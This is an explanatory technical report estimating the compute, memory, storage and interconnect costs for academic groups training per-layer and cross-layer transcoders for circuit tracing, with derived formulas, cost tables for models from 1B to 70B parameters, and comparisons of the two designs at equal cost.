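# The Compute Cost of Training Transcoders and Cross-Layer Transcoders for Academic Groups

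## Transcoders, cross-layer transcoders and the steps of training them

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network computes in terms a person can follow. One of its main methods for language models is circuit tracing, in which researchers find which internal concepts were active while the model processed a prompt and map how each concept influenced the others and the model's next word. The model's own components are hard to use for this because many of them respond to several unrelated things. So researchers usually begin by training a transcoder, a second network that imitates part of the model with units that are easier to interpret.

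Training transcoders can take a lot of resources. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained cross-layer transcoders, the more resource-intensive of the two main kinds, on a language model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights). Most of the team works at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and the team timed its code on 128 graphics processors (GPUs). Even so, they report that the compute needed for each run kept them from scaling up further. For university groups, how much arithmetic, memory, storage and engineering does training a transcoder take? And do those requirements determine which language models academics study, or would they mostly study small ones anyway?

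### Layers, MLPs and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers (a vector) and passes it through a stack of layers. Qwen3-8B-Base, the model Zhuo and colleagues worked on, has 36 layers.

Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, works on one token at a time: it expands the token's vector into a longer one, applies a nonlinear function to the entries, and compresses the result back to the original size. Both parts add their output to the vector they started from. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the vector after layer $i$ is

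$$\mathbf{r}^{(i)} = \mathbf{r}^{(i-1)} + \mathbf{a}^{(i)} + \mathbf{m}^{(i)},$$

where $\mathbf{a}^{(i)}$ is the attention output and $\mathbf{m}^{(i)}$ the MLP output. This running sum is the residual stream. Activations are all the numbers that the model computes on a particular text, as opposed to its weights, which stay the same for every text.

The entries of the long vector inside the MLP are its neurons. They are hard to study individually because neural networks often pack many unrelated concepts into a single neuron, which is called polysemanticity. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. Superposition is possible when few of the concepts are present at once, but it causes some interference between them.

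Recent work has weakened the case against using neurons, which need no extra training. Arora and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, picks a verb that agrees with its subject. With all other neurons held at their average values, about 200 were enough to reproduce this behaviour almost perfectly. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 publicly available transcoders and found that around half or more of the feature activity in late layers came from features that each closely match one neuron. But when they searched for units that detect particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature fired on its phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the best neuron in close to none. A transcoder therefore seems most worth training when a study needs very specific concepts or concerns the early layers, where fewer features match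 single neurons.

### Per-layer transcoders

A transcoder is a kind of sparse dictionary, which describes a dense vector as a combination of a few features from a long list. Each feature should be active on a single recognisable concept. The list is much longer than the vector, often 32 times or more according to *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025). The best-known sparse dictionary, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), usually reconstructs its input activations. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can stand in for the MLP's computation.

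Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, developed the version with one transcoder per layer, the per-layer transcoder or PLT. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the MLP's input for one token and $\mathbf{y}$ its output. The transcoder computes

$$\mathbf{a} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

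The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row per feature, and that row determines how strongly the feature responds to the input. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so many features can be inactive. The decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ has one column per feature, the vector it adds to the predicted output when active. The number of features is the dictionary width.

Training adjusts these weights to make the following loss small:

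$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{y} - \hat{\mathbf{y}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{a} \rVert_1.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, the sum of all feature activations. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy to trade for fewer active features.

### Cross-layer transcoders

Models often carry the same concept through many layers, and a set of per-layer transcoders (PLTs) learns a separate feature for it in each. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports that, with PLTs, the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" produced a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen features. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reads from one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. With a CLT, the whole chain in this example collapsed into features in layer 1.

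For a model with $L$ layers, the equations become

$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'},$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \lVert \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} - \mathbf{y}^{\ell} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{i} \tanh\!\left(c\,\lVert \mathbf{w}_{i}^{\ell}\rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\right).$$

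JumpReLU sets a feature to zero unless its value exceeds a learned threshold. In the penalty, $\mathbf{w}_i^{\ell}$ is the concatenation of all of feature $i$'s decoder vectors, and $c$ is another constant. Because tanh levels off at one, the penalty behaves roughly like a count of active features, and a strongly active feature adds little more to it than a moderately active one.

The sum over $\ell'$ is where the extra cost comes from. Take a toy model with three layers:

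| MLP output to predict | PLT decoders | CLT decoders |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 1→1 | 1→1 |
| Layer 2 | 2→2 | 1→2, 2→2 |
| Layer 3 | 3→3 | 1→3, 2→3, 3→3 |
| Total | 3 | 6 |

Both kinds need three encoders, but the CLT needs more decoders, so it has nine matrices to train while the PLTs have six. At equal dictionary width, every matrix in the table is the same size. The gap widens with depth because each added layer needs a decoder from every layer before it. The CLT is also harder to train in pieces, because three decoders jointly predict layer 3's output and so have to be trained together. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues point out in *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025) that a group can train PLTs a few layers at a time, whereas a CLT needs all of its layers at once.

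Sparsity is measured by L0, the average number of features active on a token. Papers count it either per layer or summed over all layers, and the two are easy to confuse. Zhuo and colleagues allowed an average of 10 active features per layer, or 360 over their model's 36 layers. They controlled the number with TopK, which keeps only the highest-scoring features and needs no sparsity penalty. With JumpReLU, researchers have to guess a penalty, train, and then check the resulting L0. Zhuo and colleagues aimed for 360 in their own JumpReLU run and got 452. When each attempt is a full training run, bad guesses add significantly to the total compute.

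### From text to a tested circuit

To collect activations, the researcher first runs the language model over a large body of text and records the input and output of each layer's MLP for every token used. Some groups save these activations to disk as a cache. Lindsey and colleagues put the size of such a cache at more than 130 terabytes for a billion tokens from all layers of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Other groups generate activations during training and discard them after use. Zhuo and colleagues did this with a buffer that mixed tokens from many texts, so that no batch came from just a few.

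The next step is to train the transcoder. It predicts the MLP outputs for a batch of tokens, the training code computes the loss, and an optimiser adjusts every weight to reduce that loss. Zhuo and colleagues repeated these steps about 98,000 times, with 32,768 tokens in each batch.

Training gives each feature a pair of vectors (or, in a CLT, an encoder vector and several decoder vectors) but no description of what it responds to. To find that out, researchers run the transcoder over more text and collect the passages on which the feature is most active. Dunefsky and colleagues read such passages for 50 transcoder features and 50 SAE features from one layer of Pythia-410M, a small research model, without knowing which were which. They judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable. Reading by hand is impractical for a dictionary with millions of features, so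 *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), a software library for training CLTs, includes a pipeline that collects the passages and has a language model write the descriptions.

Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model that only approximates the original. With the largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained on an 18-layer research model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on about half of their test prompts, which they had chosen to exclude easy predictions. To study a single prompt, they therefore add back the transcoder's error at each layer and token as a fixed term. They also freeze the attention patterns and the rescaling factors that the model applied on that prompt. The corrected model gives exactly the original's output, and each feature's input is now a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's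 tokens and the error terms.

An attribution graph shows those contributions as arrows. Computing the arrows into one feature takes one backward pass, a sweep through the model from later layers to earlier ones, so the full graph needs one pass for every active feature. With a hundred features active per token, a 20-token prompt needs about 2,000 passes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) limits the graph to the 7,500 most influential features, partly because larger graphs are hard to fit in memory. Researchers then prune the graph until a person can read it.

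The replacement score measures how much of the graph runs through features, as opposed to unexplained error. First, scale the arrows into each node so that their absolute sizes add up to one, and call the resulting matrix $\hat{A}$. The total influence of one node on another, along paths of any length, is an entry of

$$B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \cdots = (I-\hat{A})^{-1} - I.$$

Every path back from the output ends either at a token of the prompt or at an error term. The replacement score is the share that ends at a token:

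$$\text{replacement score} = \sum_{e\,\in\,\text{prompt tokens}} B_{\text{output},\,e}.$$

Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error term, and the feature gets 75% of its input from a token and 25% from another error term. The score is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The completeness score, a more lenient measure, is the average non-error share of each node's immediate inputs, weighted by the node's influence on the output. In this example it is about 0.78.

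A graph is only a hypothesis, since the transcoder may reach the right output by a different route from the model's. To test it, researchers change a feature's activation, inject the altered result into the original model, and check whether the rest of the model responds as the graph predicts. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for "36+59=", Ameisen and colleagues saw one pathway for the last digit and others for the rough size of the sum. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95 with high confidence, so the last digit changed but the size stayed about right. Other checks matched the graphs less closely. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the first feature off.

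A group collects activations, trains the transcoder and describes its features once per model, if the first dictionary turns out good enough. It has to compute graphs and run interventions again for every new prompt. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026), training the transcoders took about 800 hours on Nvidia B200 GPUs, including debugging, while a single 96-gigabyte GPU is enough to reproduce the other experiments with the trained transcoders. Hanna and colleagues built their circuit-tracing library around this split between one-time training and repeated analysis. The library leaves training to other software and can run small models on Google Colab, which provides GPUs through a web browser.

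### Units of compute

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The number of FLOPs in a training run measures its arithmetic regardless of the machine. A GPU-hour is one GPU used for one hour. A figure in GPU-hours means little without the name of the card, because an H100 does far more arithmetic in an hour than older cards do.

GPU memory is the fast storage on the card, 80 gigabytes on a standard H100. During training, it has to hold the transcoder's weights and the running averages that the optimiser keeps for each weight. Lindsey and colleagues found that these take up most of the space. If a transcoder does not fit on one card, the usual solution is feature sharding, in which each card holds a portion of the features. The memory requirement can therefore set the minimum number of cards a group needs at the same time, even if the group is willing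 to train for longer.

Converting FLOPs to GPU-hours requires the run's utilisation, which is the share of the GPU's peak arithmetic rate that it achieves. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features on a billion tokens from Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. An H100 peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. The run would therefore take about 760,000 seconds, or 210 H100-hours, at 50% utilisation and 420 H100-hours at 25%.

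## How cost follows from layer count, dictionary width and training data

Four numbers are enough to reproduce the estimate for Gemma 2 2B: the total number of features $F$, the length $d$ of the model's vectors (its width), the number of layers $L$ and the number of training tokens $T$. The language model fixes $d$ and $L$, while the researcher chooses $F$ and $T$. These numbers also determine how much memory and storage a run needs. For CLTs, the memory is often harder to get than the GPU-hours.

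### Parameters

Every feature has an encoder vector of length $d$. A PLT feature has one decoder vector of the same length, so a set of PLTs covering the whole model has

$$N_{\text{PLT}} = 2Fd$$

parameters, ignoring biases, which add about one number per feature. A CLT feature in layer 1 has $L$ decoder vectors, a feature in layer 2 has $L-1$, and a feature in the last layer has one. With equally many features in every layer, the average is $(L+1)/2$, which gives

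$$N_{\text{CLT}} = Fd\left(1 + \frac{L+1}{2}\right).$$

With the same number of features, a CLT is therefore $(L+3)/4$ times as large as a set of PLTs. The ratio is 1.5 for the three-layer toy model, where the CLT has nine matrices and the PLTs have six. It is about 7 for Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, and about 11 for Gemma 2 9B, which has 42.

These networks are large compared with the language models they imitate. Gemma 2 2B has a width of 2,304, so a CLT with 2 million features has 67 billion parameters, more than 20 times as many as the model itself. The CLT that Zhuo and colleagues trained on an 8-billion-parameter model has 94 billion.

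Draye and colleagues publish a slightly different formula, which omits the decoder from each feature to its own layer's MLP. For a CLT on Llama 3.2 1B with 98,304 features in each of 16 layers, their formula gives 27.4 billion parameters, compared with 30.6 billion when same-layer decoders are included. The difference is 12% at 16 layers and 5% at 42, so it matters little for budgeting, but it can lead two papers to report different counts for the same design.

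### Linear or quadratic in depth

Papers describe the effect of depth in two ways that seem to conflict. Ameisen and colleagues write that a CLT has roughly $L/2$ times as many decoder parameters as PLTs, a ratio that is linear in the number of layers. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google's sparse dictionaries for the Gemma 3 models, states that parameters and unoptimised FLOPs grow with the square of the number of layers.

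Both are right, because they hold different things constant. With $F$ fixed, adding layers spreads the same number of features over more layers, and a CLT gains parameters only because the average feature writes to more layers. With the number of features per layer fixed, $F$ also grows with $L$. Doubling the depth from 26 layers to 52 multiplies a CLT's parameters by 1.9 in the first case and by 3.8 in the second. For PLTs the factors are 1 and 2.

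Neither quite describes a move to a bigger model, which is usually wider as well as deeper. Many groups set the number of features per layer by multiplying $d$ by an expansion factor. Draye and colleagues used a factor of 32 when training on Llama 3.2 1B. If that factor stays the same, a CLT grows with the square of the depth and the square of the width. The table shows how much each convention adds between Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, whose width is 3,584.

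| Held constant | Growth in PLT parameters | Growth in CLT parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Total features | 1.6× | 2.4× |
| Features per layer | 2.5× | 3.9× |
| Expansion factor | 3.9× | 6.1× |

A statement that CLTs "scale quadratically" could therefore mean anything from a moderate increase to a sixfold one, for the same pair of models.

### Arithmetic

In the forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which is 2 FLOPs. The backward pass needs two more matrix products of the same size, one to find how the loss changes with the weights and one to find how it changes with the inputs to those weights. Together they add 4 FLOPs. Dense training, in which the code computes with every feature whether or not it is active, therefore takes about

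$$C \approx 6NT$$

FLOPs for a transcoder with $N$ parameters. Ameisen and colleagues published estimates for two CLTs, which allow a check:

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Total features | 2 million | 5 million |
| Training tokens | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| CLT parameters, from the formula | 67 billion | 403 billion |
| FLOPs, from the formula | 4.0 × 10²⁰ | 7.3 × 10²¹ |
| FLOPs, published estimate | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 6.9 × 10²¹ |
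| H100-hours at 50% utilisation, published estimate | about 210 | about 3,844 |

The formula's result is about 5% too high in both cases. Part of the excess comes from the encoder. Its inputs are activations from the language model, which is frozen during training, so there is no need to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to them. Zhuo and colleagues therefore count 4 FLOPs per encoder weight instead of 6, which reduces the excess to 3 or 4%. Replacing $(L+1)/2$ decoders per feature with Ameisen and colleagues' approximation of $L/2$ removes most of the rest and gives 3.8 × 10²⁰ and 7.0 × 10²¹ FLOPs.

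The close match confirms little more than the accounting, because the published figures are also calculations. Real runs have used more compute than the formula predicts. Sparse decoding can use far less because it skips the inactive features.

Some training recipes also require computation that the factor of 6 leaves out. Transcoders tend to end up with dead features, which never activate and so waste their share of the dictionary. Zhuo and colleagues revive them with an auxiliary loss that trains them to predict the error left by the live features, which means running the decoder twice per step. By their count, a dense decoder would use 12 FLOPs per weight and token, nearly doubling the total for their CLT from 0.57 to 1.09 trillion FLOPs per token.

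Running the language model to get the activations takes comparatively little compute, at 2 FLOPs per model parameter per token. For Gemma 2 2B, it adds roughly 1% to the training compute of the 2-million-feature CLT and 9% to that of PLTs with the same number of features. This overhead rises when a group discards tokens. Zhuo and colleagues keep at most 512 tokens from each text so that every batch mixes many sources. If the texts were 4,096 tokens long, the model would process eight tokens for each one used, and the overhead for the PLTs would reach about 75%.

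### Why the 9B estimate is 18 times the 2B one

It would be natural to put the jump from 210 to 3,844 H100-hours down to the larger language model. Most of it has another source:

$$\underbrace{2.5}_{\text{features}} \times \underbrace{3}_{\text{tokens}} \times \underbrace{1.56}_{\text{width}} \times \underbrace{1.55}_{\text{depth}} \approx 18.$$

The difference in model dimensions multiplies the training compute by 2.4, and the differences in dictionary size and training data together multiply it by 7.5. Training a CLT on Gemma 2 9B with the smaller model's 2 million features and 1 billion tokens would take about 510 H100-hours.

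Two million features over 26 layers of width 2,304 is an expansion factor of 33, and so is 5 million features over 42 layers of width 3,584. The larger dictionary is therefore what a group would get by applying the same recipe to a larger model. Before training a dictionary that large, a group with little compute has good reason to test whether a larger model needs proportionally more features.

The amount of training data also grows with dictionary width. Ameisen and colleagues increased the number of training steps slightly less than in proportion to the number of features, which they describe as a best guess from earlier experiments. Their two Gemma estimates use 500 and 600 training tokens per feature. Their largest CLT on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features, was trained on about 530 tokens per feature, and their largest on the 18-layer research model was trained on about 300.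 If tokens grow nearly in proportion to features, doubling the dictionary width nearly quadruples the training FLOPs.

Adding features improves a CLT's reconstruction only modestly. Zhuo and colleagues trained CLTs on the same model with between 8,192 and 32,768 features per layer and measured the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the share of the variation in the MLP outputs that the CLT does not reproduce. Each doubling of the dictionary lowered the FVU by about 11%. At that rate, halving the FVU would take about 76 times as many features, although that is far outside the range they tested. Doubling the number of features active on each token lowered the FVU by 9% and adds no parameters, but it makes the attribution graphs denser.

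Because the curve is flat, a group with little compute could train a dictionary a quarter of the size and leave only about 25% more variance unexplained. If the group also cut training tokens in proportion, training would take a sixteenth of the compute. However, a small dictionary may lack the specific feature a study is about, and that feature's absence would barely change the unexplained variance, which is averaged over all MLP outputs.

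### Memory and the number of cards

For every parameter, training has to keep the weight, its gradient and two running averages that belong to Adam, the usual optimiser. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that 16-bit weights work well but that training becomes unstable unless Adam's averages have 32 bits. With 16-bit gradients, this comes to

$$2 + 2 + 4 + 4 = 12 \text{ bytes per parameter}.$$

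The CLT for Gemma 2 2B then needs 0.8 terabytes of GPU memory, and the one for Gemma 2 9B needs 4.8 terabytes. That is about 10 80-gigabyte cards for the first and 60 for the second, without room for activations. Keeping everything in 32 bits during training, as Draye and colleagues did for their small CLT on GPT-2, takes 16 bytes per parameter, a third more.

GPU servers commonly hold eight cards, which have 640 gigabytes of memory in total if they are H100s. Draye and colleagues' CLT on Llama 3.2 1B has about 20 billion parameters by the formula above and needs about 245 gigabytes, so it fitted on one such server with room for activations and temporary results. The CLT for Gemma 2 2B would not fit, even though that language model is only about twice as large as Llama 3.2 1B. A group with a single server could train a CLT on Gemma 2 2B with about 1.2 million features and keep a quarter of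 the memory free. On Gemma 2 9B, the same server could hold at most 660,000 features, an expansion factor of about 4. If Zhuo and colleagues' curve held over that range, the FVU would be nearly 40% higher than with 5 million features.

At 50% utilisation, eight H100s would finish the arithmetic for the 9B CLT in 20 days, which many research projects could accept. But a CLT trains all its layers together, so the run needs all 4.8 terabytes of memory at every step. Splitting each batch into smaller pieces reduces the memory needed for activations, but not for the weights and Adam's averages.

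Once a group has enough connected cards, training time depends mainly on the number of tokens and hardly on the size of the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues reserve a constant fraction of each card's memory for parameters, so a transcoder with ten times the parameters runs on ten times the cards, and each card does the same work per token. If parameters and optimiser data filled an 80-gigabyte card completely, it would hold 6.7 billion parameters and take about 22 hours per billion tokens at 50% utilisation. The 2B CLT would then finish in about a day on 10 cards, and the 9B CLT in under three days on 60.

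PLTs avoid this problem because a group can train them one layer at a time. With 5 million features in total, the PLT for a single layer of Gemma 2 9B needs about 10 gigabytes of memory. One H100 could train all 42 layers in about 15 days at 50% utilisation. For a 70-billion-parameter model with 22 million features in total, one layer would need about 54 gigabytes and still fit on one H100, but training all 80 layers on that card would take more than a year and a half.

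Google's published dictionaries fit this pattern. McDougall and colleagues trained transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, but trained CLTs only for the 270-million and 1-billion models. They handled the growth in parameters by splitting the decoder weights across many devices, which requires fast connections between them.

### Storing activations

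A cache of the MLP inputs and outputs from all layers takes

$$S = 2 \times L \times d \times b \times T$$

bytes, where $b$ is the number of bytes per value. For Llama 3.2 1B, with 16 layers, a width of 2,048 and 2 bytes per value, each token takes 131 kilobytes. A billion tokens take 131 terabytes, which matches the figure of more than 130 terabytes from Lindsey and colleagues. Draye and colleagues report about 20 terabytes for 300 million tokens from the same model before compression, where the formula gives 39. Storing one byte per value, or only one of the two vectors, would produce the lower number.

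The dictionary width does not appear in this formula, so a narrow transcoder needs as large a cache as a wide one. A CLT and a full set of PLTs also need the same size of cache, but PLTs can be trained one layer at a time. A single layer of Llama 3.2 1B needs 8 terabytes per billion tokens, and a group can delete those files before starting on the next layer, though it must then run the language model again for each layer.

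Caching all the activations quickly becomes impractical as models grow. Three billion tokens from Gemma 2 9B would take 1.8 petabytes. Zhuo and colleagues' 3.2 billion tokens from Qwen3-8B-Base would have taken 1.9 petabytes at 2 bytes per value. They instead used a buffer that holds 163,840 tokens at a time, or about 97 gigabytes. Lindsey and colleagues recommend a rolling buffer to most researchers. They add that a group caching activations in the cloud has to use GPUs there too, because cloud companies charge heavily for moving that much data out.

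With a buffer, the language model must run during every training run. With a cache, the group can compute the activations once and reuse them to try several sparsity settings. This saves little compute for a CLT, because computing the activations is a small part of the total FLOPs, but the saving matters more for PLTs.

### Network traffic

When a transcoder spans several cards, the cards have to exchange data at every step. In Ameisen and colleagues' setup, which uses feature sharding, every card receives the same batch of activations and computes its own features' contribution to the prediction. The cards then sum these contributions in an all-reduce, and each uses the total to update its own weights.

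For each token, a PLT predicts one vector of length $d$, while a CLT predicts $L$ such vectors, one for each layer. If each card holds the same number of parameters in both cases, the arithmetic per card is the same, but the CLT's cards exchange $L$ times as much data.

On Gemma 2 9B, with 2 bytes per value and a batch of 8,192 tokens, the cards training a PLT have to add up 59 megabytes of predictions, while those training a CLT have to add up 2.5 gigabytes. Each card also needs the batch's activations, which are 117 megabytes for one layer and 4.9 gigabytes for all 42. A full H100 at 50% utilisation would finish its arithmetic for that batch in about 0.7 seconds. Fast links inside a server can move the data quickly enough to keep up, but a server on 10-gigabit Ethernet, which carries at most 1.25 gigabytes per second, would need about 6 seconds to move the CLT's data.

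Zhuo and colleagues measured a milder version of this on what was presumably a well-connected cluster. With dense decoding and features split across 128 GPUs, a step took 1.03 seconds, including 0.22 seconds of communication. Lindsey and colleagues warn that weak connections between servers can severely slow training once a CLT no longer fits on eight GPUs. For a university group, sixty GPUs spread over a campus are therefore not equivalent to sixty in one cluster, even if the GPU-hours are the same.

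### Estimated costs from 1 to 70 billion parameters

The tables below apply the formulas to five models. The rows for Gemma 2 2B and 9B use Ameisen and colleagues' dictionary sizes and token counts. The rows for the other three models, marked with an asterisk, are extrapolations that use similar ratios, with expansion factors of 30 to 34 and 500 to 570 tokens per feature.

| Model | Layers | Width | Total features | Tokens | Full activation cache |
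|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B* | 16 | 2,048 | 1 million | 0.5 billion | 66 TB |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 2,304 | 2 million | 1 billion | 240 TB |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 3,584 | 5 million | 3 billion | 1,800 TB |
| Qwen3-14B* | 40 | 5,120 | 7 million | 4 billion | 3,300 TB |
| Llama 3.1 70B* | 80 | 8,192 | 22 million | 12 billion | 31,000 TB |

The costs below assume $3.53 per H100-hour, the median advertised price in mid-October 2026 across 36 listings from 34 providers (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). An index of actual transactions was 22% lower, at $2.74. The advertised rate seems the safer assumption for a small group that rents occasionally.

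| Model | Kind | Parameters | 80 GB cards needed at once | H100-hours | Price in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B* | PLT | 4 billion | 1 | 7 | 24 |
| | CLT | 19 billion | 3 | 32 | 110 |
| Gemma 2 2B | PLT* | 9 billion | 1 | 31 | 110 |
| | CLT | 67 billion | 10 | 220 | 790 |
| Gemma 2 9B | PLT* | 36 billion | 1 | 360 | 1,300 |
| | CLT | 400 billion | 60 | 4,000 | 14,000 |
| Qwen3-14B* | PLT | 72 billion | 1 | 960 | 3,400 |
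| | CLT | 770 billion | 120 | 10,000 | 36,000 |
| Llama 3.1 70B* | PLT | 360 billion | 1 | 14,000 | 51,000 |
| | CLT | 7.5 trillion | 1,100 | 300,000 | 1.1 million |

All entries assume dense training, 12 bytes per parameter, and 50% utilisation of an H100's peak of 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second. The card counts exclude activations and the language model. A 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per weight needs two more cards. PLTs need one card because the group trains them layer by layer. The prices cover one successful run and exclude storage, failed attempts and staff time.

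The CLT and PLT entries for each model have the same number of features, so the difference between them is the added cost of the cross-layer decoders. This comparison can't establish which kind gives better circuits for the money. All the PLT entries are extrapolations, because Ameisen and colleagues published estimates only for CLTs. One measurement suggests that these extrapolations are about right. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained five sets of transcoders on all layers of Gemma 3 4B in about 140 hours on H200s, which have the same peak arithmetic rate as H100s and more memory. Each set therefore took about 28 hours, close to the table's figure for Gemma 2 2B.

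The 70B entries are the least certain because they depend heavily on the assumption that the dictionary and the training data grow with the model. If a CLT on Llama 3.1 70B used the same 5 million features and 3 billion tokens as the 9B row, training it would take 17,000 H100-hours and cost about $60,000, compared with $1.1 million in the table. It would still need about 255 cards at once.

EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that H100 rental prices rose again in the week to 28 November, and puts Nvidia's newer B200 at 9.52 dollars per hour. A B200 has a little over twice the memory and arithmetic rate of an H100, so the 9B CLT would need about 27 of them instead of 60. At that price and the same utilisation, the run would cost around 17,000 dollars instead of 14,000. The extra 3,000 dollars could well be worth paying for a group that can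 get 27 connected cards but not 60.

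## Experiments comparing per-layer and cross-layer transcoders at equal cost

A group with one eight-card server can train PLTs on every layer of Gemma 2 9B, while the CLT estimated above for the same model needs about 60 cards. How much the group loses by using PLTs depends on how the two compare when trained with the same compute. Most published comparisons instead give them the same number of features, so the CLT has several times as many parameters.

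### Equal features and equal cost

Ameisen and colleagues trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on their 18-layer research model. The CLT had 10 million features, and so did the PLTs combined. In the graphs for an analogy prompt, the average path from the prompt's tokens to the output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with the PLTs. For a passage from a patent, the replacement score was 0.61 with the CLT and 0.37 with the PLTs, but the completeness scores were almost the same, at 0.80 and 0.78.

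Path length probably explains most of that difference. The replacement score multiplies the non-error shares along each path, so it falls as paths get longer. A non-error share of 0.80 over 2.3 steps gives about 0.60, and 0.78 over 3.7 steps gives about 0.40. This check is rough because the path lengths and scores come from different prompts, but it suggests that the PLTs explained each step about as well as the CLT did.

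The CLT also took much more compute to train. The research model has 17 MLPs, so a CLT with the same number of features as the PLTs has five times as many parameters and takes about five times as much arithmetic to train on the same data.

At a fixed training cost, Ameisen and colleagues found CLTs better than PLTs on some metrics and comparable on others. They explain that each CLT feature costs more, but a CLT needs far fewer features to reach the same performance. On their model, a CLT with a fifth as many features as the PLTs has the same number of parameters. They did not use sparse kernels, which would have reduced the CLT's arithmetic more than the PLTs'. They conclude that CLTs are at least as cost-effective, but they expect that groups that find PLTs easier to train will also get interesting results with them. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat this comparison because the research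 model is private.

### The replication on GPT-2 and Llama

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind ran a similar comparison on public models. Most of their runs used 100 million training tokens and the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers. They gave the PLTs 131,072 features per layer and the CLTs 32,768. By the formulas in the previous section, the PLTs had about 2.4 billion parameters and the CLTs 2.3 billion, so training them took nearly the same number of arithmetic operations.

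They then computed unpruned attribution graphs for 260 prompts and compared replacement scores at different levels of sparsity. CLTs generally scored higher when a few hundred features or fewer were active per token, the range researchers use in practice, but PLTs were "not dramatically worse". CLTs also scored higher on Llama 3.2 1B.

The comparison may slightly disadvantage the PLTs, which had four times as many features as the CLTs but were trained on the same 100 million tokens. The PLTs therefore had about 64 tokens per feature and the CLTs about 250, while Ameisen and colleagues assume 500 or more in their compute estimates. PLTs with half the features and twice the tokens would have used the same compute and might have scored better.

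PLTs also need less tuning. In Lindsey and colleagues' runs, JumpReLU gave the best CLTs but needed careful tuning of several settings that affect each other. For PLTs, TopK did about as well as JumpReLU with less tuning. Comparing only single successful runs leaves out this difference.

Vision models show an even smaller gap. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) compared PLTs and CLTs on ViT-B/32 by replacing its MLPs and testing how well it still classified images without further training. CLTs matched or slightly beat PLTs when the replacement affected only the token that summarises the image, and performed comparably when it affected all tokens. Both did badly when they replaced every layer for every token.

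Comparing scores across papers is a poor way to estimate the gap between PLTs and CLTs. Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 for CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, well above the 0.61 in the patent example, but the models, prompts and sparsity levels all differ. To find out whether its PLTs are good enough, a group has to compare their scores with a CLT's on the same prompts.

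### Skip connections

Several designs try to get the benefits of a CLT at a price closer to that of PLTs. The simplest is the skip transcoder, introduced in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025). It adds a linear map from the MLP's input straight to the predicted output:

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{a} + W_{\text{skip}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}.$$

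The extra matrix has $d^2$ entries, which adds less than 2% to the parameters of a PLT with an expansion factor of 32. In principle, the skip connection can let a PLT do some of what a CLT does, because what an early feature writes to the residual stream can pass through later layers' linear maps and contribute to their outputs.

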